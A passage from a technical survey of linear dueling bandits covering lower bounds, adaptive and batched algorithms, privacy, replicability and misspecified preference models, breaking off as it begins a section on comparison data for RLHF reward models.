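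This argument applies only when both options are good. If the learner always includes the best option but pairs it with a poor opponent, the best option still wins almost every time, and the results give little information about how much better it is. So even someone who cares only about the first option's quality has a reason to choose a strong opponent.

For linear utilities between −B and B, the regret of SI-CDB is of order d√(BT) + d²B²/κ², up to logarithms. The second term is larger than GINOP's, and for B = 5 and 20 features it dominates until T is around 10²². SI-CDB can also be slow, because each duel requires a search over all plausible utility functions and all opponents.

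### Informative options that nobody would choose

When only the final recommendation counts, the learner can show poor options if they provide more information. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026) study this in *Learning What to Recommend*, for a learner that shows one option at a time and receives a yes or no. The probability of a yes is σ(w\*·x), so an option that nearly everyone likes gets the same answer almost every time.

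Let s be the slope at the best option. For large enough T, some problems provably force an expected simple regret of order d√(s/T), measured in the probability of a yes. This bound falls as saturation increases. A smaller slope makes utilities harder to estimate, with errors of order d/√(sT), but a given utility error then changes the probability of a yes by only about s times that error.

The MULOG algorithm repeatedly shows the option x that maximises √σ'(w·x) times the slope-weighted norm of x, over all options and all plausible weights w. Its bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, apart from a term that shrinks as T^(−3/4) and still depends on κ. THATS, a faster randomised version, has a bound √d times larger.

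In an experiment with 128 options, each with at least a 95% chance of getting a yes from people, these algorithms needed several thousand answers to reduce simple regret to 0.01. After Liu and colleagues added 14 options with chances near one half, most runs needed only a few hundred answers. The algorithms used the new options to learn the weights. Methods designed for low cumulative regret avoided them because showing a poor option adds to that regret.

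Duels often make such probes unnecessary, because a learner can compare two excellent options with each other, and the outcome is uncertain even if people would say yes to each of them almost every time. When the remaining options have very similar features, the learner can still use removed options as probes, as in the transductive designs, provided that the duels are not too lopsided.

*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner request either a rating of one option or a duel between two. Both kinds of answer depend on the same weights w\*, so they can be combined in a single information matrix. In the logistic case, a yes-or-no rating of x contributes x xᵀ weighted by the slope at w\*·x, and a duel contributes z zᵀ weighted by the slope at w\*·z. If all the options are excellent, ratings are saturated but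 duels are not. If one option is far better than an average one, a duel between them is saturated, but a rating of the average option is still informative. One version of the algorithm also accounts for the cost of each kind of answer, so it can favour ratings when their lower cost makes up for the information they lack.

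## Lower bounds and methods that choose one comparison at a time

The duel counts so far are sufficient for phased elimination. To judge them, we need to know the fewest duels with which any method could succeed, including one that picks each pair after seeing the previous answer.

### How few duels could be enough

Suppose a learner names the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true weights are. Let x\* be the best option under the weights w\*, and let w′ be a weight vector under which a different option is best. The learner must then answer x\* with probability at least 1 − δ under w\* and at most δ under w′. This is possible only if its duels tend to come out differently under the two vectors.

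For a duel with difference vector z, let D(z) be the average log-likelihood ratio between w\* and w′ when w\* is true. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the learner holds N(z) such duels on average, a standard inequality gives

Σ N(z) D(z) ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)).

It holds even if the learner chooses each pair in the light of all earlier answers. For logistic answers, D(z) is at most (z·(w′ − w\*))²/8, because the slope σ' never exceeds 1/4. Let n be the expected total number of duels, λ the expected shares of the pairs, and u = w′ − w\*. Then

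n · uᵀV(λ)u / 8 ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)).

This must hold for every w′ with a different winner, so the nearest one sets the limit. For a rival x with gap Δ to draw level with x\*, the change u must satisfy u·(x\* − x) = −Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Δ² ≤ uᵀV(λ)u · ‖x\* − x‖²,

with the norm taken for V(λ)⁻¹ as before. Equality holds when u is a multiple of V(λ)⁻¹(x\* − x), so the smallest possible uᵀV(λ)u is Δ²/‖x\* − x‖². (At that point x only ties with x\*, but the slightest further change makes it the winner.) Since n must be large enough for every rival, and no shares can do better than the best ones,

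n ≥ 8ψ · log(1/(2.4δ)), where ψ = the minimum over designs λ of the largest ‖x\* − x‖²/Δ².

This is the same ψ that determined the number of duels for a planner who knows w\*. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* proves a bound of this form for numerical measurements with normally distributed noise.

In the example, ψ = 6.25. The nearest weight vector with a different winner is (0.8, 0), where (1,1) and (1,0) tie. With δ = 0.05, every reliable method therefore needs at least 106 duels on average. Using the exact value of D(z) instead of the bound raises this only to about 110.

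| | Duels |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | 106 |
| Planner who knows w\* | 604 |
| Phased elimination, typical run | 3,350 |
| Phased elimination, slowest run | 16,000 |

The planner's formula is ψ · log(2(K − 1)/δ)/(2κ²). If every slope were 1/4, the factor 1/(2κ²) would be 8, as in the lower bound, and the two formulas would differ only inside the logarithm. With κ = 0.157, the factor is about 20, which accounts for a factor of 2.5 between the top two rows. The union bound accounts for most of the remaining difference.

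Phased elimination needs more comparisons because the gaps aren't known in advance. The previous bound on its total was L · 32ψ · log(2/δ')/κ², where L is the number of phases. This bound contains the same ψ as the lower bound, so the method adapts to the problem about as well as any method can, apart from κ, a constant and logarithms. The constant can be large, as the table shows. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* reports that an algorithm by Karnin for linear measurements matches the lower bound exactly as δ goes to 0, by alternating exploration with verification. The paper describes the algorithm as impractical because its exploration uses a fixed G-optimal design.

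### Finding the answer can cost more than checking it

The bound 8ψ · log(1/(2.4δ)) can be far too low when there are many options and δ is an ordinary value like 0.05. Suppose a shop has 1,000 shoes and can only compare each of them with one baseline shoe. One of the 1,000 beats the baseline 99.9% of the time, the others lose to it 99.9% of the time, and the features don't help identify the winner. A planner who already knows the winner could confirm it with one or two duels. A learner has to try about 500 shoes on average to find it, because seeing one shoe lose gives almost no information about the others.

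Jun and colleagues prove that linear utilities do not rule out such problems. Their theorem takes a constant a of at most 1/2 and at least 12.2/a² features. It constructs e^(a²d/4) options of length 1 such that any learner with a failure probability below 1/16 needs, for some weights, a number of questions of the same order as the number of options. In terms of the minimum slope, that number is of order

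(1/κ)^((1−a)/(1+3a)).

The gaps in these problems are large, so the usual lower bound requires only about log(1/δ) questions. Jun and colleagues call their result a "moderate confidence" bound because the usual one becomes informative only when δ is below about e^(−e^d).

So the number of samples must sometimes grow with 1/κ, even though the phased algorithm RAGE-GLM keeps 1/κ out of the term that multiplies 1/Δ². But the exponent is close to 1 only in very high dimensions. With a = 0.1, it is 0.69 and the theorem needs 1,220 features. With a = 0.5, 49 features are enough, but the exponent is only 0.2.

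The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about single options. It also applies to duels if the learner may compare options only with a baseline whose features are all zero, since the difference vector is then x itself. It does not cover the case where the learner may compare any pair. The shop could then compare two of the losing shoes with each other, which may be much more informative.

### Worst-case regret

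For cumulative regret, two lower bounds appear in the literature, √(dT) and d√T. They apply to different sets of options.

Saha proves a lower bound on regret of order √(dT) for a finite list of K options that may change before each duel. The proof turns any dueling algorithm into an algorithm for ordinary linear bandits. When the dueling algorithm proposes x and y, the learner tries both, receives each one's utility plus independent Gumbel noise, and reports the option with the larger reward as the winner. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so x wins with probability σ(w\*·(x − y)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. T duels become 2T trials with twice the regret, so the known lower bound for linear bandits also applies to duels when T ≥ d². Saha also shows that the rate remains √(dT) when people pick a favourite from a larger set.

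The rate d√T applies when the options fill the whole unit ball. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove it for T above a multiple of d². A rough version of the argument gives every weight the value a or −a. The best option then has coordinates ±1/√d, with the same signs as the weights, and one wrong sign costs 2a/√d in utility. A difference vector has squared length at most 4, so a duel can devote only about 4/d of it to an average coordinate. After T duels, the sign of a typical weight is still uncertain if a is about √(d/T). The learner then gets a fixed fraction of the d signs wrong and loses about

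d · (a/√d) · T = d√T.

The two rates are compatible, because the upper bound for K options, √(dT log K)/κ, also grows like d√T when K is exponential in d. With 1,000 options and 20 features, √(dT log K) is about 12√T, while d√T is 20√T. Both lower bounds describe the worst problem for a given T, but on a fixed list with a clear winner, regret stops growing once the learner has found the winner.

Papers report earlier bounds inconsistently. Li, Zhao and Gu credit Saha with a bound of d√T, but Saha's theorem gives √(dT). They also say that an earlier bound by Bengs and colleagues is too low by a factor of √d, whereas another paper cites that bound as d√T. Checking which set of options a theorem assumes is safer than relying on a citation.

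### Choosing each duel after the last answer

Most methods for linear duels update their estimate after every answer. They usually allow a new list of options before each duel, for example when each duel involves a new customer. Saha introduced two such methods, MaxInP and Sta'D. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) introduced CoLSTIM. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di and colleagues, 2023) introduced VACDB. The algorithm of Li, Zhao and Gu is FGTS.CDB.

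| Method | How it picks the pair | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Among options that could still be best, the two whose difference is most uncertain | d√T/κ |
| Sta'D | Any pair too uncertain for the current stage; once all are accurate, the apparent best and its strongest challenger | √(dT log K)/κ |
| CoLSTIM | The highest fitted utility after adding random noise, then the challenger with the highest fitted utility plus uncertainty | d√T |
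| VACDB | Within a layer of similar accuracy, the pair with the highest total utility plus uncertainty | From d to d√T, depending on the noise |
| FGTS.CDB | The favourites of two randomly drawn weight vectors | e^B · d√T, where ‖w\*‖ ≤ B |

MaxInP is the easiest to analyse. After some random duels, it fits ŵ to all the data. It calls an option x promising if, for every other option y,

ŵ·(x − y) + η‖x − y‖ > 0,

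with the norm taken for V⁻¹ and η large enough to make the confidence bound valid for adaptive queries. The best option passes this test. For any other promising x, the fitted lead of x\* over x is at most η‖x\* − x‖, so the true gap is at most 2η‖x\* − x‖. MaxInP duels the promising pair with the largest norm, so both of its options have gaps of at most 2η times the norm of the difference vector it duels. These norms shrink as data accumulate, and their sum over T duels is of order √(dT), up to a logarithm. Since η is of order √d/κ, the regret is of order d√T/κ.

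In the running example, with a budget of 10,000 duels, the adaptive confidence bound gives η ≈ 22. If the fitted utilities stay close to the true ones, MaxInP alternates between the two diagonals for about 700 duels, after which (0,0) is no longer promising. Option (0,1) goes about 100 duels later. The remaining duels are all between (1,1) and (1,0), until (1,0) drops out after about 3,100 in total. The regret is about 930. A typical run of phased elimination takes 3,350 duels with a regret of 1,070, so with only two features there is little to choose between them. (Both figures leave out the burn-in and use κ = 0.157.)

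With more features, the √d in η matters. Sta'D avoids this factor by sorting duels into stages of increasing accuracy, much as SupCB-GLM does. Sta'D also starts with random duels, and anyone implementing it should divide these among the stages to avoid the error in SupCB-GLM.

In Saha's simulations with 10 features and 50 options, both methods had lower regret than three earlier algorithms. MaxInP often did better than Sta'D despite its weaker bound, but with 80 options and 1,500 duels it fell behind as the number of features grew.

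CoLSTIM also works when the win probability is some other increasing function of the utility difference. Its table entry follows Li, Zhao and Gu. Bengs and colleagues themselves state a bound of order √(dT) · log T on average regret, which is smaller by a factor of √d, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

The bound for VACDB depends on the total variance of the answers. If the better option always won, the regret would be of order d, up to logarithmic factors in T. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, a learner with low regret mostly compares closely matched options, so the variance stays near its maximum of 1/4. In the example, even the most lopsided pair has a variance of 0.178, so using the true variances could reduce a bound proportional to the square root of their sum by at most 16%. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh,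 Park and Paik, 2025) obtains a similar bound for utilities modelled by neural networks. Its theory requires a network width of order T⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 duels, compared with T¹⁴ in earlier work.

FGTS.CDB is a form of Thompson sampling, so it explores by drawing weight vectors at random. It draws two independently from a distribution that favours vectors that fit the past answers, then duels the best option under one against the best option under the other. The distribution also favours vectors under which some available option would have been much better than the opponent in a past duel. This "feel-good" term keeps the learner from settling too early on a mediocre option. The method doesn't need to list the promising options, so it can handle a continuous region if a program can find the best option for given weights. The factor e^B is roughly 1/√κ when utility differences can reach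 2B, so the bound also depends less on κ than Saha's do.

Li, Zhao and Gu tested their method with 32 options, 2,500 duels and up to 15 features. It had much lower regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM, even though they tuned each of those methods over four settings. It also did well without the feel-good term, a case the theorem does not cover. Neither these experiments nor Saha's included phased elimination with an optimal design, so they don't show which approach needs fewer answers.

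### Waiting for answers

Phased elimination keeps each fit separate, so it ignores about a quarter of its answers. It may also collect more answers than it needs, because it checks for eliminations only at the end of a phase. In return, it avoids the factor of √d on finite lists, and its labellers can work in parallel. A typical run of the example has two rounds of labelling, whereas MaxInP would wait for an answer about 3,100 times.

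Late answers make the difference larger. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, study a learner that goes on dueling while it waits. Each answer arrives within M duels with probability q, and otherwise the learner treats it as lost. Their method duels the option with the highest fitted utility against an optimistic challenger, and gives each answer that arrives a weight of 1/q to make up for the lost ones. Its regret bound is of order

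M · d√T/(qκ).

With M = 100 and q = 0.8, that is 125 times the bound for immediate answers. In phased elimination, the learner can plan 1/q times as many duels, here 25% more, and wait at most M duels at the end of each phase. Both methods assume that whether an answer arrives does not depend on what it is, so neither is reliable if people who dislike both options tend not to reply.

A one-at-a-time method can also work in batches, as Deb and colleagues do with MaxInP. They keep the fitted weights and uncertainties fixed until the determinant of V, with a small multiple of the identity added at the start, has grown by a factor of e. An uncertainty computed at the start of a batch is then at most √e ≈ 1.65 times what it would be with up-to-date data, so delaying the updates does little harm. When options have length 1, the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most about d log(1 + 4T/d)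 over T duels, which limits the number of batches to about the same amount. With 20 features and a million duels, there are at most about 240 batches. If the list of options never changes, each batch repeats a single pair.

That is far fewer rounds than a million, but phased elimination needs even fewer, at most 8 phases when the smallest gap is 0.01. Batching also does not remove the √d, because the method still reuses old answers.

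### Private answers

Planned batches also help protect the privacy of the people who answer, with little loss in performance. Saha and Asi use differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's answer changes the probability of any later sequence of duels by at most a factor of e^α. A smaller α means stronger privacy.

Within a phase, the fitted weights depend on the answers only through the number of wins for each pair. Once per phase, Saha and Asi add Laplace noise with scale 1/α to each total. One answer changes one total by at most 1, and shifting the Laplace distribution by 1 changes its density by a factor of at most e^α. Everything the learner does afterwards uses only the noisy totals, so the privacy guarantee extends to all later duels.

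In phase 1 of the example, each diagonal pair has 499 duels. The randomness of the answers alone gives the number of wins for (1,1) over (0,0) a standard deviation of about 9.4. With α = 1, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 and raises the total to 9.5. With α = 0.1, the privacy noise nearly doubles the total, to 17. The privacy noise doesn't grow in longer phases, so with 10,299 duels on one pair in phase 3, it adds only 4% to the standard deviation even at α = 0.1.

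If Laplace noise were instead added to every answer, the noise would build up along with the data. With α = 1, the learner would need about 12 times as many duels for the same accuracy in phase 1. The protection would be stronger, since even the learner would never see the true answers. Saha and Asi also considered a standard method for releasing running totals privately, but their error analysis doesn't work for it because the noise may point in directions that the chosen pairs do not cover.

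In their theorem, privacy adds regret of order d⁶/(κα) to the d√T/κ term. The added term is the smaller of the two only when T exceeds d¹⁰/α². For α = 1, that means about 1,000 duels with 2 features and ten trillion with 20. This condition is much stricter than the one they give, which describes privacy as free when T is much larger than d.

Most of the d⁶ seems to come from the proof. In the earlier problem with 1,000 options and 20 features, the first phase had 28,300 duels on at most 210 pairs, or about 135 per pair. The variance of each pair's total is then at least 21, and privacy noise with α = 1 adds 2, so about 10% more duels should make up for it. Saha and Asi cite a lower bound of order d log(T)/α for private linear bandits, so a much better theorem may be possible. For K options without features, they show that the extra regret is of order K/α, up to logarithms, and that no private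 algorithm can do better.

The printed algorithm's equation for the weights includes the burn-in duels in the predicted wins, but sums the observed wins only over pairs in the current design. From phase 2 on, it may therefore omit the observed wins for burn-in pairs that involve options that are no longer active. To correct this, the learner should also include a noisy total for each of those pairs. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each answer still affects only one total.

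### Repeatable runs

If two teams run the same method on different people with the same preferences, they will usually compare different pairs, which makes a dataset hard to audit. Deb and colleagues call an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs with the same internal random numbers but independent answers have probability at least 1 − ρ of choosing the same pair in every duel.

Phased elimination makes so few decisions that two runs often hold the same duels, even without special precautions. In about 8% of runs of the example, phase 1 removes all three inferior options, and in nearly all others it leaves only (1,0) and (1,1). Two runs therefore match about 85% of the time. Two runs of MaxInP would almost never match throughout, because an option can stop being promising after any answer.

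Deb and colleagues guarantee a chosen level of agreement by rounding the estimates to a grid, which both runs shift by the same random amount. If two estimates of a number differ by s and the grid spacing is h, a rounding boundary falls between them with probability s/h. Otherwise, both runs continue with exactly the same number. For 99% agreement, the spacing must be 100 times the difference between the estimates, so rounding loses a lot of accuracy.

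Their linear algorithm, RepMaxInP, rounds the fitted weights at the start of each batch of MaxInP. With d coordinates and B batches, there are dB chances for the runs to diverge, and the confidence width grows by a factor of about dB/ρ. Since B is of order d, the regret rises from d√T/κ to

d³√T/(κρ),

up to logarithms. With 2 features, 19 batches and ρ = 0.1, the width is at least 380 times what it would be without rounding. Reaching the same accuracy would take more than 140,000 times as many duels. Fewer batches would reduce this cost, which is an argument for rounding the results of phased elimination instead, but Deb and colleagues do not analyse that combination for linear utilities.

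They do analyse it for K options without features. Their algorithm RepBTM-SST compares each surviving option with random survivors, uses new answers in each phase and doubles their number from one phase to the next. Its regret bound contains a factor of K²/ρ². Nobody has proved that a factor of this size is necessary.

They tested this algorithm on six styles of article summary, with a language model as the judge and ρ = 0.25. All 30,000 comparisons matched in 79.5% of paired runs. Without the rounding, they all matched in 29% of paired runs, and with Beat-the-Mean, an ordinary elimination method that does not plan its duels in batches, they all matched in none. These runs used tuned confidence widths instead of the ones in the theorem. The paper reports no experiment with RepMaxInP.

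## When people's preferences do not fit the model

The guarantees so far assume that a single weight vector w\* generates every answer. If that is false, more duels narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values. This does more harm under elimination than under continued sampling, because an option removed by mistake never returns, whereas a method that keeps every option and refits after each answer can still revise its ranking.

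### Utilities that are only roughly linear

Suppose some weight vector w predicts every utility difference to within ζ, so that the true difference for a pair is w·z + e(z) with |e(z)| ≤ ζ. To isolate the effect of e, imagine so many duels that noise no longer matters. Suppose also, for the moment, that people report utility differences as numbers and the learner fits them by least squares. The error in the fitted difference for any z₀ is then

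z₀·(ŵ − w) = Σ λ(z) e(z) z₀ᵀV(λ)⁻¹z.

Each |e(z)| is at most ζ, and an average of absolute values is at most the root of the average square, so

|z₀·(ŵ − w)| ≤ ζ √(Σ λ(z) (z₀ᵀV(λ)⁻¹z)²) = ζ‖z₀‖ ≤ ζ√d.

The last step is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. Lattimore and colleagues prove this bound for ordinary linear bandits. With logistic answers, each duel also carries a weight between κ and 1/4, which multiplies the bound by at most 1/(2√κ). Since w·z₀ can itself be off by ζ, the fitted difference can miss the true one by up to

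b = ζ(1 + √d/(2√κ)).

With 20 features, κ = 0.157 and ζ = 0.05, b is 0.33, which already exceeds the target error of phase 2.

No method can avoid this amplification in general. Lattimore and colleagues construct a list of options with nearly perpendicular feature vectors, in which one option has value δ and all the others have value 0. A linear function predicts every value to within ζ, yet the learner sees no difference between options until it tries the one with value δ. On average it must try at least ½·exp((d − 1)ζ²/(8δ²)) options to find it. With 400 features and δ = 2ζ, that is about 130,000 options. With 20 features the formula gives less than 1, so the bound matters mainly for long feature vectors.

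In the elimination proof, ξ + b replaces ξ as the error of a fitted difference. An option can therefore eliminate x\* even if it is worse than x\* by less than b. The best remaining option can be eliminated in the same way in each later phase, so the losses can add up to b times the number of phases. Over T duels, Lattimore and colleagues' regret bound gains a term of order ζ√d·T log T, which grows faster than √T.

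If b is known, the learner can raise the removal threshold to ξ + b. The best option then always survives, and every survivor is within 2(ξ + b) of it. Phases with ξ far below b achieve little. Usually b is unknown, and *Pure Exploration in Kernel and Neural Bandits* (2021) shows that the safe number of phases is hard to find because it depends on which options will survive. One alternative is to report a set of good options instead of a single winner. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyses a phased method that does this when the linear model is only approximate.

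The guarantees are better if the model is accurate for options close to the best. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the error for each option is at most ρ times its gap. As the learner removes poor options, the gaps of the remaining ones shrink with ξ, and so do the model's errors. If ρ is of order 1/√d, the amplified error stays a fixed fraction of ξ, and a modified phased elimination keeps regret of order √T. The argument relies on duelling only the remaining options, because reusing a removed option, as in the transductive designs, would reintroduce its large error.

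### How the best option gets removed

Suppose either feature in the running example is valuable on its own, but having both is slightly worse than having one. The first phase still duels only the two diagonal pairs. The fit again matches both exactly, with ŵ₁ + ŵ₂ = 1.2 and ŵ₁ − ŵ₂ = 0.1, so ŵ = (0.65, 0.55).

| Option | True utility | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1.3 | 0.55 |
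| (1,0) | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| (1,1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The fitted lead of (1,1) over the true best option, (1,0), is 0.55, which exceeds the elimination threshold of 0.5. With 998 duels, the learner keeps (1,0) in about a quarter of runs, and only because of noise. In the other runs it removes (1,0), almost always along with (0,1), and recommends the third-best option. Ten times as many duels would raise the chance of this mistake from 76% to 99%.

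If (1,0) had survived, phase 2 would probably have compared it directly with (1,1). That comparison would have been sound, because a linear utility can exactly describe the preference between any two different options. The bias came from including options that the learner was about to discard.

Continued sampling makes recovery possible but does not guarantee it. Lattimore and colleagues describe a problem with a changing list of options in which LinUCB, a standard method that never eliminates options, learns biased weights from the early rounds. It then picks the worse of two options in every round of the second half.

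An even simpler failure can occur with only one feature. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, place three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear utility can rank them only from left to right or from right to left, so the middle option can never come first. An optimal design compares only the two ends. If the right end leads the left by 1.2, the fit puts the middle option 0.6 behind the right end. Phase 1 then removes the middle option without ever showing it to anyone, even though everyone might have preferred it, as with answers of medium length.

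The usual remedy is to add features. In the four-option example, adding the product of the two features makes the utilities exactly linear, with weights 1.4, 1.3 and −1.5. The design value rises from 2 to 3, so phase 1 takes about 1,500 duels instead of 998.

### The wrong curve and careless answers

Utilities may be linear even when the win probability is not the logistic function of their difference. Suppose people add independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 to each utility and choose the higher total. In the example, the log-odds of a win are 1.13 to 1.17 times the utility difference, so the logistic fit is nearly right, with a slightly longer weight vector. But the minimum slope, which occurs at the largest permitted difference of √2, is 0.134 instead of 0.157, so the planned phases are too short.

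In *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback*, Gupta, Saha and Katariya (2021) simulated this kind of noise with seven features and people choosing the best of three options. Their batch elimination method still returned the right answer after about 24,000 choices, while a version that never adapted its design needed 167,000. This was a mild test because the normal and logistic curves are so similar.

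Careless answers do more harm when utilities are far apart. If a fraction c of answers are coin flips, the win probability becomes (1 − c)σ(u) + c/2. With c = 0.2, the log-odds in the example are 0.77 to 0.80 times the true difference, so the ranking does not change, but telling close options apart takes about 1.6 times as many duels. At a true difference of 4, the factor drops to 0.51, because no option can win more than 90% of the time. The log-odds are then no longer linear in the features, and the amplification by √d applies.

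Randomising which option appears on the left makes the answers of someone who always picks one side equivalent to coin flips. The learner can estimate c from questions with an obvious answer and include it in the model. The log-likelihood is then no longer concave, so it may have several local maxima.

### People who disagree

Suppose half of the annotators like long answers, with a weight of 1.5 on length, and the other half dislike them, with a weight of −1.5. When two answers differ only by one unit of length, each wins half the time, so the pooled weight is zero. The fitted model therefore describes the annotators as indifferent to length, although none of them are. If 60% like long answers and 40% dislike them, the pooled weight is 0.26, a mild preference that no annotator has.

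Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects answers but is missing from the model. They prove that if pairs are drawn uniformly and each option has its own free utility, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda score, the average probability of beating the other options. The score reflects how many people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot that learns from mostly wealthy students says less about a grant for poor students, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the minority.

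Restricting utilities to be linear adds to the problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements for combining preferences. A linear model fitted to pooled preferences can rank b above a even when every annotator prefers a to b. Nasipuri and colleagues give each option its own adjustment and find the smallest total adjustment that respects unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, a version that keeps only the linear part had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

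Disagreement also makes the confidence bound too narrow if a few people answer many duels each. Suppose ten annotators from the evenly divided population each answer 100 duels on one pair. The standard error of the win rate is about 0.10, because it depends mostly on how many of the ten like long answers. If the 1,000 answers were independent, as the bound assumes, the standard error would be 0.016. Drawing a new person for every duel makes the answers independent, but the pooled weights remain just as unrepresentative.

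Fitting separate weights for each group describes people better, but it requires a full set of duels for each group and a record of who gave which answer. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that even a model with a distribution of utilities for each option loses this information, because it does not record that the person who liked one long answer also liked the next.

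### Cycles

Three equal groups of people might rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of utilities to the options can produce these majorities.

The outcome of elimination then depends on which pairs the learner compares and how often. If it compares all three pairs equally often and the features allow any utilities, the options appear tied and the procedure never ends. If it compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted utility of A exceeds that of C by 1.39, so the learner removes C, although C beats A two times in three. Leaving out a different pair would produce a different winner. Nasipuri and colleagues break every cycle by dropping some majority preferences, but never unanimous ones. This yields a ranking, but the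 choice of which preferences to drop is partly arbitrary.

### Checks to run before removing anything

Optimal designs make it hard to detect that the model is wrong, because they use few pairs and the model may fit those pairs perfectly, as it did in the four-option example. The most useful check is therefore calibration on held-out duels, including pairs that the design leaves out. In the example, the fit predicts that (1,1) will beat (1,0) in 63 of 100 duels, but the expected number under the true preferences is 45, a difference of more than three standard errors. For larger problems, one can group the held-out duels by predicted win probability and compare each group's average prediction with its win rate. One should also group the duels by option, because a good overall average can hide a large error for one option.

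Asking the same people to compare the same pair again separates noise from disagreement. If a pair splits 50/50, everyone may be indifferent, or half may firmly prefer one option and half the other. If people answer again later without remembering their first answer, those who are indifferent repeat their choice half the time, while those with firm preferences nearly always do. The 73% agreement between annotators that Deb and colleagues cite is not enough by itself to distinguish these cases.

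One way to test a triple of options is to add the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under any Bradley–Terry model the sum is zero, whatever the features. If each of these three wins has probability 0.60, the sum is 1.22, and about 70 duels per pair are enough to detect the difference from zero four times out of five. The sum can also be nonzero when there is no cycle. Deb and colleagues give an example in which A beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.80, while B beats C with probability 0.95. The order is consistent, but the sum is 1.76. With many options, it makes sense to test triples among the leading ones and correct for the number of tests.

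Finally, the learner can **reserve some duels for removed options**. Showing that (1,0) is better than (1,1) takes about 780 direct duels, since it wins only 55% of them. Showing that the model's prediction for this pair is wrong takes about 60. Testing predictions for many removed options, chosen partly at random, therefore takes fewer duels than rerunning every contest. If a prediction fails, the learner should bring the option back and revise the features before continuing. Answers from the reserved duels, like those from a pilot study, should stay out of later fits.

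### Methods that assume less

In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) replace the difference vector with a known feature vector for each pair. The win probability is still a known increasing function of a weighted sum of features, but the win probabilities need not be consistent with any ranking of the options. The target is the option with the highest Borda score, which exists even when preferences are cyclic. After a burn-in, the algorithm computes a G-optimal design over pairs, runs about d/ε² duels, fits the weights and averages each option's predicted win probabilities to estimate its score. For a finite list of options, the error in each score is of order ε, up to κ and logarithmic factors.

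If the features are plain difference vectors, the Borda winner is the option with the highest utility, so any benefit must come from additional pair features. One option is to add the products xᵢyⱼ − xⱼyᵢ, which can represent cyclic preferences. This increases the number of features from 20 to 210, and at ε = 0.05 it raises the sample count d/ε² from 8,000 to 84,000.

Cumulative regret, now measured in Borda scores, also grows faster. Wu and colleagues prove that it is at least of order (dT)^(2/3) in the worst case, and their algorithm matches this up to factors involving κ and logarithms. In their worst-case example, good options tie with each other and differ only in how often they beat bad ones. The learner must keep showing bad options to find the best one, so elimination cannot reduce the regret from exploration.

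Borda scores also depend on which options are on the list. In Deb and colleagues' example, option 2 has a higher average than option 1, although option 1 beats both others. Adding copies of option 3 would widen option 2's lead. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to remove the effect of such copies. Phased elimination happens to help in the three-option example, because it removes the weak option 3 first and then compares the other two directly.

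Someone who wants option 1 in that example is looking for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other more than half the time. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that one exists. Comparing it with every rival takes a number of duels of order

log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δ²,

where Δ is here the winner's win probability against a rival minus one half. With the original utilities of the four-option example, this is about 430, so ignoring the features costs little. With 1,000 options and a winner that beats each rival 60% of the time, it is about 300,000, because the number of options takes the place of the number of features.

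The learner can sometimes use far fewer duels by finding, for each losing option, any opponent that clearly beats it. Suppose the winner beats 999 rivals only 51% of the time, but each rival loses to 100 others 80% of the time. The formula above gives 30 million duels, while finding and confirming the clear defeats takes about 145,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Such savings require cycles among the losers, because in a consistent ranking the runner-up loses only to the winner and the learner has to resolve that close contest.

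Saad and colleagues also use elimination, but more cautiously. Each round drops only the lowest-scoring eighth of the options, and dropped options can still serve as opponents. At the end, the algorithm tests whether the evidence supports its answer. If not, it doubles the budget and restarts with the full list, which brings back any option removed by mistake.

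## Collecting comparisons for reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training then adjusts the language model, called the policy in this literature, so that its responses score highly under the reward model. Collecting the comparisons and fitting the reward model amount to holding duels and fitting utilities, so much of the theory applies. Training the policy has no counterpart in phased elimination, and it changes what the comparisons have to achieve.

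### Prompts, responses and features

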